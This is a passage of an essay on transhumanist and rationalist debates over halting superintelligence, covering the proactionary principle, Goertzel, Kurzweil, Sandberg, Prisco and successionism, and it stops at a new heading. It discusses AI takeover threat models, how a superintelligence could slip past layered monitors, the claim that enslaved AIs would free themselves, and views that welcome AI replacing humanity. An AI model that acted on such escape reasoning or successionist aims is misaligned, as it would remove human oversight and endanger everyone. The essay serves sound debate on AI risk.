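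The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes a suitable test from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capabilities. A technique that brings alignment two years closer and superintelligence three years closer fails this test, even though it is real alignment research. Nobody can measure those effects precisely, but a method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its makers is more likely to pass than one that mainly makes the model follow instructions better. Funders could reasonably favour the detection method.

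As an alternative, Nielsen proposes "coceleration", which means advancing safety and capabilities together. It includes protections outside the AI system, such as secure buildings and better institutions. He compares optimists who deny the danger to a cancer patient who decides to be positive and carry on as if nothing were wrong. But he admits he has no full plan for increasing the supply of safety, and institutions usually change more slowly than software.

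### When delay becomes a ban

Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and the protection against it is fifteen years away. If extra funding cuts the fifteen years to eight, the protection will arrive first, and nobody will need to ban the technology. Buterin's critics in the AI safety community told him there wasn't enough time to do this for AI, because superintelligence might be only six years away. Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. If both figures were right, researchers would have to work five times as fast, or someone would have to delay superintelligence.

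Buterin called this the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay. In 2025 he responded by suggesting legal liability for harm done by AI, perhaps extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability was not enough, he would support having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies all approved their continued operation every week. Each approval would apply to every chip, so a country could not easily keep its own running while the rest stopped.

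He thinks a year or two could be enough because a year of emergency effort might achieve as much as a century of complacency. That may be true of writing secure software or installing filters, but it can't be true of raising a generation of enhanced children, and Yudkowsky would deny that it is true of alignment. People who agree on the principle can want a halt of one year or thirty, depending on how much they think extra effort can shorten the work.

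They also disagree about whether defence could succeed. Unlike a virus, a superintelligence that wanted to harm people would search for gaps in their defences, such as a building without air filters. If extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns, humans with weaker AI tools and far more resources might still contain it. If the returns do not diminish rapidly, nobody can list in advance the attacks to defend against. Safety would then depend on getting the superintelligence's goals right before anyone switched it on, and clean air and secure software would not make up for getting them wrong.

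Bostrom had considered a similar case in 2002, in the same paper in which he expressed doubts about bans. He imagined that somebody had developed advanced nanotechnology, and that destructive replicators would be much easier to build than any defence against them. He argued that governments should then stop the technology from spreading until countermeasures were in place, monitor its use and, if persuasion failed, threaten or use force against countries that refused to join. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for AI followed much the same reasoning. Differential development supports a halt when protective technology will take longer to develop than the dangerous technology, a single failure could be fatal, and no milder measure will delay the danger for long enough.

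A halt would help only if it worked, and Bostrom's original doubts apply to it. Sandberg found that bans tend to succeed when a technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. The most advanced AI needs such facilities for now, but many people want it and no single authority can decide whether to ban it. Nielsen replies that locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. That is a good defence of bans in general, but it is weaker for AI because a single violation might kill everyone.

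Delaying superintelligence is also risky, because superintelligence might protect people from other threats. Toby Ord roughly estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over a century, or about one percentage point over thirty years. If a safe superintelligence would have removed that risk entirely, a thirty-year halt would have to reduce the danger from AI by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile, considering only these two risks. Anyone who puts the danger from AI at 10% or more could easily think a halt would achieve that.

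The principle also implies that a halt should end once the protection is ready, whereas MIRI's proposal does not clearly specify an end. But Nielsen thinks there may be technologies that no defence could ever beat, in which case the only protection would be never to develop them. If superintelligence is one of these, the halt would have to be permanent, and the people who support it would lose the future they are trying to protect. Their position makes sense only if they believe that alignment can be solved, but not in time without a halt.

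## The proactionary principle applied to AI

In 2004, almost two decades before MIRI called for a halt, Max More drafted the proactionary principle, a general rule for deciding when to restrict a technology. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Because the rule came from the Extropians' own institute, it is a fair test of whether people who make an exception for AI have abandoned their old principles. Much of it counts against a halt, but some of it counts in favour. Whether it supports a halt overall depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone would survive to adapt to it.

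### A reply to the precautionary principle

The principle grew out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held in 2004, chaired by Natasha Vita-More. More's *The Proactionary Principle* lists Kurzweil, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute among the ten keynote participants. People at the summit criticised the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible serious harm justifies restriction even without proof.

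Governments agreed to a weak version of that rule in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under it, they should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

Max More thought every version of the precautionary principle was biased against progress. In his view, people who rely on it imagine the worst a technology could do, forget its benefits and assume that restricting it hurts nobody. More (2010) gave the example of a patient who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. He argued that the FDA was then too cautious and set the field back by years, when it could have required extra safeguards or improved the informed consent process. Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint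 about the FDA, so he and More disagree far less about medicines than about AI.

More accepted some forms of caution. In a lecture on nanotechnology, More (2006) approved of seat belts and air bags, though he found Joy's call for relinquishment frightening. He said his own principle was biased against neither innovation nor caution.

### The ten components

In the version dated 29 July 2005, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More wrote that there were nine components but listed ten:

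1. Freedom to innovate: this freedom is valuable to humanity, so people who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof.
2. Objectivity: base forecasts on science and an explicit procedure, use disinterested experts, and have someone argue the opposite case.
3. Comprehensiveness: consider all reasonable alternatives, including no action, and estimate what people would lose by abandoning the technology.
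4. Openness: take into account the interests of everyone who might be affected.
5. Simplicity: use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. Triage: deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
7. Symmetrical treatment: judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
8. Proportionality: consider restrictions only if a harm is both severe and reasonably probable, make allowance for people's ability to adapt, and keep the restriction in proportion.
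9. Prioritisation: put human and other intelligent life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
10. Renewal: set a trigger for revisiting the decision when conditions may have changed.

More's first draft had only seven components and did not include openness, simplicity or renewal. In a November revision posted to the Extropians' list, More (2005) moved triage into prioritisation and added a component called "respect tradeoffs". In it, he recognised that people value things differently and recommended letting them make their own choices where possible.

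### What counts against a halt

The proactionary principle would require MIRI to justify its treaty, rather than require AI companies to prove that superintelligence is safe. Yudkowsky adopted the opposite rule for his own project in 2002. More did not specify how much proof the principle requires. MIRI might be able to establish a substantial risk, but it could not prove that disaster was nearly certain, because nobody can test a machine that does not exist.

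Triage counts more heavily against a halt, because cancer and malaria are killing people now and superintelligence has killed nobody. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that human extinction has a base rate of zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. But, as Elmore replied to a similar argument, nobody would survive human extinction to record it. Triage works well for drugs because harm to the first patients is evidence that can protect later ones. If applied strictly to extinction, it would never allow anyone to act to prevent it, because only the extinction itself would be conclusive proof of the threat.

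How More's preference for addressing immediate threats before distant ones applies to AI depends on when superintelligence is likely to arrive. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a dire forecast about AI in 2025, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Someone who thinks it could arrive within five years without such a delay should consider it a more immediate threat than old age is to a healthy person of forty.

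Treating natural and technological risks equally means counting ageing as a risk, and Mindplex reported that More stressed ageing in the January 2026 debate. For extinction, however, equal treatment makes AI look worse. Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Anyone who accepts those rough figures should worry about AI a thousand times as much as about all natural causes combined.

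More's last major argument against restriction is that people learn by acting. Doctors, for example, discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. More called this "looking while leaping", a phrase he borrowed from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. He named machine intelligence among the technologies that precaution would block. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, makes the economic version of the argument, which is that companies improve their products and lower their costs by making mistakes, and restrictions deprive them of the chance.

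The economist Joshua Gans (2024) used a model of AI adoption to work out when this argument holds. He found that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse adoption. That is a good reason not to hold back AI products that people can withdraw. It offers much less support for building a superintelligence, because its critics expect that nobody could switch it off.

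### What leaves room for a halt

Proportionality gives the case for a halt its strongest support. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be, and More gave a harm less weight only to the extent that people could adapt to it. Nobody could adapt to extinction, so it would keep its full weight. MIRI's proposed controls on chips and research are drastic, but they could still be proportionate if extinction were likely enough.

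Supporters of a halt would also have to compare it with the alternatives. In his lecture, More advised people to ask how to proceed with a technology, not only whether to. For AI, the alternatives include building narrow systems, making companies liable for harm, or preparing for a short slowdown at a critical moment, as Buterin suggests. Supporters would also have to consider what others would do during a halt. More pointed out that no terrorist would submit a nanotechnology weapon to the FDA for approval, so regulation would do little to stop the people he feared most. Ben Goertzel, applying the principle in *The Ethics of Creating Transformative Technologies* (2009), granted that a peaceful world with a benevolent central committee for technology should almost surely manage powerful inventions very differently. Supporters of a halt have to show that governments in the world as it is could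 agree on enough to make one work.

Openness is easier for AI risk advocates, because superintelligence would affect everyone. But a halt would also harm patients who are waiting for cures. Max More's later idea of respecting tradeoffs works for experimental drugs, since one patient can take a risk that another refuses. It doesn't work for a machine that might kill everyone, because people who refused the risk would die along with those who accepted it.

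More gave priority to threats with irreversible effects, which also favours caution about AI. He later added that irreversibility alone does not make a change significant, but extinction clearly would be significant. However, the deaths of people who might have been cured without a halt are also irreversible. These deaths are more certain than a catastrophe, and he ranked more certain threats higher. He recommended choosing the measure with the highest expected value, but gave no other formula for weighing a fairly certain loss against a much larger but less certain one.

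MIRI's open-ended halt conflicts with the proactionary principle's component on renewal. The AI Futures Project's proposal fits that component better because it specifies a year. MIRI could largely resolve the conflict by scheduling a review every few years, which would not commit anyone to restarting AI development if the danger remained.

### The two numbers that decide the result

Expected value is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause and by the share of that loss that survivors could not repair. Suppose a halt would halve the probability but sacrifice 1% of everything humanity stands to lose. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why people who follow the same rule reach opposite conclusions.

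| Probability of catastrophe | Share of the loss survivors could repair | Expected loss a halt would prevent | Worth a cost of 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 5% | Yes |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% | No |
| 0.1% | None | 0.05% | No |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | No |

Under these assumptions, a halt is worthwhile only if catastrophe is fairly likely and nobody could recover from it. If a halt sacrificed only 0.01%, it would be justified in every row but the last.

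The principle therefore does not forbid a halt. Someone could accept all ten of its components, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and support a halt. Max More opposes one mainly because he thinks the risk is low, while the sociologist Steve Fuller, another advocate of the proactionary approach, thinks humanity would recover.

### More's estimate and David Wood's reply

More applied the principle to AI in his 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He wanted people to consider how much good superintelligence could do, and he objected to regulation that blocks an innovation until someone proves it safe. To assess the danger, he used a list of conditions from the blogger Rohit Krishnan. In *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, Krishnan had proposed an equation modelled on the Drake equation, which astronomers use to organise their guesses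 about alien civilisations.

The list has eight conditions. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive. If all eight are necessary, the probability of disaster is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The result is about 0.4% if each probability is 50%, but 43% if each is 90%, so the method does not guarantee a small number.

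David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, disputed the method. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) argued that there are several separate routes to catastrophe. Hackers might take over an AI, its designers might make a mistake, or it might interact with other AIs in ways nobody foresaw. The probabilities of these routes add up, so five independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a total of nearly 10%.

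An estimate of the risk should use both methods, multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each route and then combining the results across routes. Krishnan's list goes wrong if some of its conditions are unnecessary, and "unique" probably is, since several AIs could be as dangerous as one. Wood's method can also go wrong, because anyone can raise the total by inventing more routes or counting the same one twice.

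Wood also accused More of offering a false choice between stopping AI and rushing to get its benefits. He imagined travellers who see a beautiful valley beyond a dangerous river. They can look for a safer crossing or build a bridge instead of turning back or plunging in. He recommended letting people make and learn from mistakes that cause only local "harm", but treating possible global "ruin" differently.

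More replied under Wood's post three days later. He denied that he wanted AI as fast as possible without safety measures, and pointed out that his essay had recommended several measures that would slow development, including product recalls, insurance, and liability for the makers and users of AI that causes harm. He opposed a central department of AI, which he expected to repeat the record of American nuclear regulation. He argued that industries capture the agencies that regulate them and that the agencies have poor incentives of their own. He conceded more on the arithmetic, writing that he had felt uneasy about multiplying and that Wood's method made sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought his own list of obstacles suited the specific scenario of AI doom.

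More's reply refutes the charge that he wants to rush, but liability, his preferred remedy, has a serious gap. It works because courts can make a company pay, and after an extinction there would be no courts. Even a much smaller disaster could cost more than any company or insurer owns. Liability might still prevent extinction by making companies careful about smaller accidents with the same causes.

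Wood's middle way does not defend MIRI either. He insisted that people who worry about AI do not claim everyone is doomed unless all development of advanced AI stops. Yudkowsky and Soares come very close to claiming that, and they think nobody yet knows how to build the bridge.

More has since given another reason to expect people to cope. In two essays from 2025, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*, he questioned the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. He expects a surge of progress instead, slowed by economic, social and organisational obstacles. When a reader pointed out that American productivity grew 110% from 1950 to 1985 but only 79% over the next 35 years, More agreed that there was no trend towards faster growth and that AI had not yet changed this. If he is right, people would have more time to notice problems and respond. But productivity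 statistics are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, and More acknowledged that many people who expect a singularity predict a break in the trend.

### Fuller on risk as opportunity

Steve Fuller takes the principle further than More does. In their book *The Proactionary Imperative*, he and Veronika Lipinska claim that precaution has held back human potential by putting protection from harm above the benefits of risky experiments, according to David and Meredith's review of the same name. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller called Bostrom's concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He complained that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat and never considers what a superintelligence's radical changes might make possible.

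Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who planned for life after a thermonuclear war. Kahn assumed that a large part of humanity would die but that the rest could rebuild, and Fuller thinks a catastrophe is much more likely to leave survivors who can rebuild than to kill everyone. Preparing for catastrophes can produce useful inventions even if they never happen. He credits the Cold War with the internet, which he says grew out of plans for communicating after an attack.

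Fuller adds that Bostrom separates humans from machines too sharply. People might merge with their technology, or move their minds out of the human body. He also expects later generations to adopt values that make the change look good to them, though he admits that those who did not survive it might disagree.

A year later, again for the IEET, he denied that humans could make a weapon powerful enough to annihilate themselves, or that they were too weak to recover from their errors. He recommended designing society to be easy to repair after an unexpected disaster, instead of trying to make it withstand every foreseeable one.

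That is good advice for wars, pandemics and failing power grids, but it does not answer Bostrom, whose concept covers only disasters from which humanity could never recover. Kahn's plans always had survivors to carry them out. Fuller has to assume that superintelligence would leave survivors too. Yudkowsky denies this, and Fuller offers little evidence for it beyond humanity's survival of the Cold War. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) states the objection: "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct." Its author thinks extinction is more likely than not and wants an international ban on building more powerful AI.

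Fuller's complaint about the spirit of transhumanism is even weaker. Bostrom wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism" and that its supporters should take the possible extinction of intelligent life very seriously. People who want to improve the human condition without limit have an unusually strong reason to avoid extinction. Fuller can fairly say that other transhumanists value risk-taking more, but that is a difference of temperament within the movement and does not make Bostrom less of a transhumanist.

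### Whether either principle can guide a decision

The philosophers J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle doubt that anyone can settle such disputes by choosing a principle. In *Knowing and acting* (2013), they argued that More had made the two principles look like opposites by caricaturing precaution. Nobody seriously wants to stop all industry or to release totally unknown chemicals without studying them. The real disagreement is about how much people should know before they act, and both principles cover a range of answers.

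They also described a cynical view that people choose whichever principle supports what they already want. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking but proactionary about wind and solar power. Yudkowsky could face the same accusation, since he wants faster drug approval and a halt to AI. He can reply that the risks differ in scale. That is a reason for different policies, but it comes from facts about drugs and AI rather than from either principle.

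The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Precautions & nature* that the strong precautionary principle is incoherent, because every regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids the steps it requires. Applied to AI, it would forbid companies to build superintelligence, which might kill everyone, but it would also forbid governments to halt it, since a halt might leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. Optimists who make an exception for AI therefore cannot rely on "better safe than sorry" and have to compare the two dangers.

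Holbrook and Briggle suggested replacing the argument about the burden of proof with one about the "burden of risk". In each case, people would decide who should do the research to reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which possible harms, and who would have to repair them. AI companies could reasonably pay for the research, since they expect to profit from the technology. But everyone would share the risk of extinction, including people who never use AI, and nobody could promise to repair that harm.

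## Transhumanists who reject the exception

Max More and Yudkowsky argued about AI on 9 January 2026, in an unmoderated online discussion with Sandberg and Vita-More. Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, hosted it. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described the four as longtime friends and complained that debate about general AI had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

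Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, quotes the speakers at some length. Giulio Prisco, who followed the Extropians' list in the 1990s, wrote another account for Mindplex and placed himself in the transhumanist camp. The two accounts agree on which speaker held which view.

### What the four disagreed about

More asked Yudkowsky whether his prediction applied only to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky said it applied to any superintelligence built as a "black box", whose makers cannot follow its reasoning. He said he would begin to reconsider only if people built something very different and far more transparent. He had also become more pessimistic about transparent designs after watching how people handled black boxes.

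More found this compelling as a story but not as a proof. He asked why many AIs with different starting points and training would all turn against people, and why none of them would make trade-offs or settle for a good enough result. He also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because they were running short of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. But AI has helped to settle research problems, which counts against his point about novelty.

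Vita-More wanted people to merge with AI instead of fearing it. On her website, Human+ AI Project, she objects that the metaphors "black box" and "paperclip maximizer" assume rigid goals and leave out feedback, oversight and adaptive design. She thinks Yudkowsky treats a possible outcome as inevitable.

Sandberg stood between the two sides. He took the danger seriously and thought that treaties, even obscure ones, have enormous force, so he found Yudkowsky's plan for the United States and China to bomb a defector's data centres less fanciful than it sounds. But he pointed out that AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor than uranium enrichment. He also told the others that he had nearly synthesised a bioweapon with a language model's help, and he considered such misuse a more concrete near-term danger than superintelligence. He disagreed with Yudkowsky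 about how safe a system has to be.

Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". This is largely right, since all four want people to survive, live much longer and become more than they are. Their clearest difference in values concerned coercion. More argued that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to human freedom. Whether a halt requires such a regime is a question of fact, but people who agreed on the odds of tyranny could still disagree about whether survival was worth that risk.

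### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel did not take part in the debate, but he has made the most detailed case that Yudkowsky asserts doom without showing it. Goertzel and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute wanted much the same future. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, began their list of shared views by agreeing that involuntary death is bad and that it is possible to enhance people by merging them with technology. In 2008 the institute had helped to fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source attempt to build general AI.

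In 2010, in an essay carried by the IEET, Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He had never found a clear argument for the claim, so he assembled one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people.
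2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to make itself vastly more intelligent in a short time (a "hard takeoff"), and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless its design is provably friendly, an AI that goes through a hard takeoff will probably not respect people's right to exist.

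Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but doubted the second, because human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress up to that point. He had no firm opinion about the fourth and thought people would learn more by experimenting with early systems. He also didn't think anyone could supply the proof of safety, because nobody can state "friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

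He proposed building systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying their ethics, and then deciding as a species what to do next. In 2010 he listed a pause as one option, but by 2025 he considered a halt "next to impossible".

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel added that the premise about random minds is irrelevant because nobody will build a mind at random. Developers, he argued, will start from some version of human values and give the AI the job of serving at least some people. He also argued that intelligence and kindness tend to go together in practice. He said that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, that humans extend compassion more widely than other mammals, and that training already influences how language models behave. He concluded that an AI designed for self-reflection, used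 in education and medicine, and governed by many people would probably turn out well.

People who make the exception can agree that developers will not choose a mind at random, yet deny that developers will get the mind they want, because several sets of motives could produce the outputs that training rewards. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written exchange with Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky said that raising a child works through particular mechanisms in the human brain, which an AI would lack. He did not think it would be enough even if an AI happened to share one or three of them.

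The comparison with mammals is weak evidence for Goertzel's view. Mammals raise their young and many live in groups, so their warmth may come from that history rather than from intelligence. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent mammals, and they kill members of neighbouring groups.

His criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence is much stronger. A Lawfare reviewer similarly found that the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares have softened the claim slightly. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that the book's title does not express complete certainty and compare it to a warning shouted at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. They still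 call extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

If those questions are open, they undermine confidence in safety as well, and Goertzel grants that nobody can rule out extinction.

Goertzel also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AI as impossible. A reader commented under his essay that their book's argument covers only superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Goertzel thinks language models lack the architecture for human-level AI, and he says his team's system, Hyperon, is very different from them. Hyperon might therefore fall outside the book's claim, though Yudkowsky's remarks in January suggest that he would need a lot of persuading.

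### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, who opened the January event in an interview with Vita-More, expects people and machines to merge, so he expects no contest between them. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he wrote that AI is "not an alien invasion". He sees it as the latest in a line of tools that began with a stick some early hominid used to reach a branch. He predicts that in the late 2030s robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to artificial neurons in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence a million times. If he is right, people will share in whatever superintelligence can do, and a halt would only delay their own growth.

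Kurzweil declined to sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. He thought the threshold "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague, and that companies and countries that paused might fall far behind those that did not. He wanted narrower safety measures that would not delay research in medicine and energy.

He expects AI to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and surpass it immediately, but he does not expect the brain connections until the late 2030s. For most of a decade, then, unenhanced people would share the world with machines far more intelligent than they are. Someone would have to align those machines before the merger, even if he is right that it is coming.

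Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that enhanced people could keep pace with AI even once the enhancement technology existed. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares such people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to race against the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but racing cars would arrive sooner. A contributor to *We have to Upgrade*, an online discussion of the subject, estimated that people with implants would stay competitive for a few weeks or months. After that, the machine part would have improved so much more than the brain that the combination would basically be an AI, and the alignment problem would return because its behaviour would depend on the machine's goals.

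An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) nevertheless calls the idea a common view in Silicon Valley. It reports that D. Scott Phoenix told that year's TED conference that people who resist brain chips will give in, as they did with smartphones.

Yudkowsky still has some hope for making people smarter without relying on AI, and in January he gave another reason: one can check whether making a friendly person smarter has worked. When Sandberg brought up copying human brains into computers, Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" copies who would modify one copy, watch what happened and proceed from there. This was the point on which the two came closest to agreeing, though without a halt to AI development the method would probably come too late.

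### Layers of imperfect protection

Sandberg argues against demanding certainty by using the "Swiss cheese" model from the study of accidents. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. He thinks nobody can prove a complicated mind perfectly safe, and that human brains are also messy systems with changeable goals. Safeguards with different weaknesses will rarely all fail at once, so a society with enough of them could be approximately safe. In his account, Prisco mentions a "technological immune system" of this kind, with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" to deal with hostile AI.

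Suppose five safeguards each stop 90% of a dangerous AI's escape attempts, and their weaknesses are unrelated. Only one attempt in 100,000 will get past all five. But if there is a 1% chance that all five share a flaw the AI can exploit, the risk is at least 1%, a thousand times higher. Five monitoring programs built on similar models could easily share such a flaw.

The holes in the model line up by chance, but an intelligent opponent would look for a way through. Soares makes this case by comparison with computer security in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction with Nate Soares* (2025). Yudkowsky compared reading an AI's thoughts to playing a game against an alien whose mind one has learned to read. The advantage is real, but the alien is already smarter and keeps getting smarter.

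Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, and asked whether people could build enough of them. He suggested that the answer depends on the kind of threat. Antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without a central authority, but nuclear weapons need central control, and AI might fall somewhere in between. Layers make sense for AI systems that can do only limited damage, because they catch most failures and people can repair the rest. But they would have to hold every time against a superintelligence that can kill everyone after a single failure.

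Some transhumanists would make other AIs one of the layers. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* describes the hope that ordinary people will see many different vast minds arguing politely under civil rules and holding one another to account. In the recorded debate *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, Miller similarly wanted to decentralise power and preserve human institutions as AI advances. Relatedly, More asked why AIs with different training would all turn on people.

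Yudkowsky answers that AIs need not share a goal to endanger people, since AIs with quite different aims could all have a use for the land and energy that people depend on. They might check each other's power and still have no reason to protect anyone else's. The hope that having many AIs would keep people safe is better founded if at least some of the powerful ones care about people, which again requires someone to solve alignment.

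### Mind children

Another argument treats AIs as humanity's children. The roboticist Hans Moravec named this argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to take over from humanity, and *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical article in Truthdig, quotes him calling them "the children of our minds". Parents do not expect to control their children forever, and they expect their children to outlive them. On this view, people should bring AIs up well and then let them go.

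Prisco holds a version of this view. In *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (Mindplex, 2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he agreed that nobody can solve the alignment problem, since people cannot impose their wishes on beings much smarter than themselves. But he drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a superintelligence would have a wider range of values than people do, with room for compassion. After the January debate he added that AIs kept as slaves would find ways to free themselves, so people and AIs should trade and make concessions. Vita-More calls this "bilateral alignment". She thinks a machine that expresses preferences may deserve moral consideration whether or not it is conscious, and that someone who takes everything they can from each deal soon runs out of trading partners.

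Yudkowsky replied in the debate that having many goals does not make an AI kind. Bill Gates wants many things, he said, but he is not going to give you a billion dollars. An AI with a thousand goals that leave people out would treat them much as an AI with one such goal would. Making concessions to the AI doesn't solve this problem either. Trading partners hold back partly because neither can easily take everything from the other, but a superintelligence could. Whether it repaid earlier generosity would depend on its values, which Prisco says nobody can choose for it.

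Sandberg offered a more hopeful precedent. Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet it "totally lost control" of humans, who care about far richer things, and AI might outgrow its makers' aims in the same way. Yudkowsky called nature wonderful but also pretty horrifying, and did not want to bet on it. The precedent is also less comforting for AI's makers, who are in the position of natural selection. Humans turned out interesting, but they use contraception, which limits the spread of their genes.

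Prisco admits that an AI might consume the Earth, but says that a random shooter might also kill him tomorrow, and that this possibility doesn't keep him at home. That is a good reason to ignore very small risks. The daily chance of meeting such a shooter is far below one in a million, and he gives no grounds for thinking the risk from superintelligence is nearly that low.

### Who would accept replacement

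Goertzel wants to become a "transhuman superbeing" but also wants the human race to continue as long as anyone wants to stay human. He, More, Kurzweil and Vita-More reject a halt because they expect people to survive superintelligence or become part of it. Better evidence about the danger could in principle lead them and Yudkowsky to agree.

Some people would accept human extinction if something better followed. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses "successionist" for ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He thinks it "kind of arrogant" to suppose that the human form should last for ever, which turns the charge of hubris against people who want humanity to survive. An invitation-only symposium on building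 a "Worthy Successor" took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 Vox article, the symposium's organiser told a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

Prisco is harder to classify because he expects something smarter to replace today's humanity, and calls this a cosmic duty, but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that sudden extinction should not happen. He also quotes a footnote in which they say that life from Earth, superhuman AIs included, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". He disagrees with them mainly about whether developing AI quickly would lead to that future.

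Yudkowsky and Soares answer the successionists in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. They say they do care about other minds, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like their own. They think killing everyone would be monstrous in itself, and they also expect the AI that replaced us to be a poor successor. It might not be conscious, and even a conscious AI might not want to fill the universe with flourishing lives. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an escaped AI kills everyone on Earth, burns the children of alien civilisations too, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches. No two puppets ever say the same thing, so the result is extremely complex, but Soares considers it worthless.

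This is a strong reply to anyone who values what the successors would experience or create. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be conscious, so a careful successionist also has reason to want delay. But the reply doesn't work against someone who values intelligence for its own sake, regardless of what that intelligence does.

People can also object to AI replacing humanity without thinking that extinction is likely. *Why I am not a successionist* rates the risk of extinction from AI as low, but expresses concern that many people in AI safety would let a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI replace humanity. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander considered whether AIs would be more acceptable successors if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals, and valued art and curiosity. People who would accept such an AI as a successor can still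 support a halt today, because they do not trust current methods to produce it.

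## The accelerationist charge of betrayal

Transhumanists such as More and Sandberg argue with Yudkowsky as old friends who disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe. Accelerationists, many of them investors and software engineers, are more likely to call him a traitor to progress. The charge has some basis, since he once told his supporters to resist any regulation of AI. One of his early funders now presents him as a model of the Antichrist.

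### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

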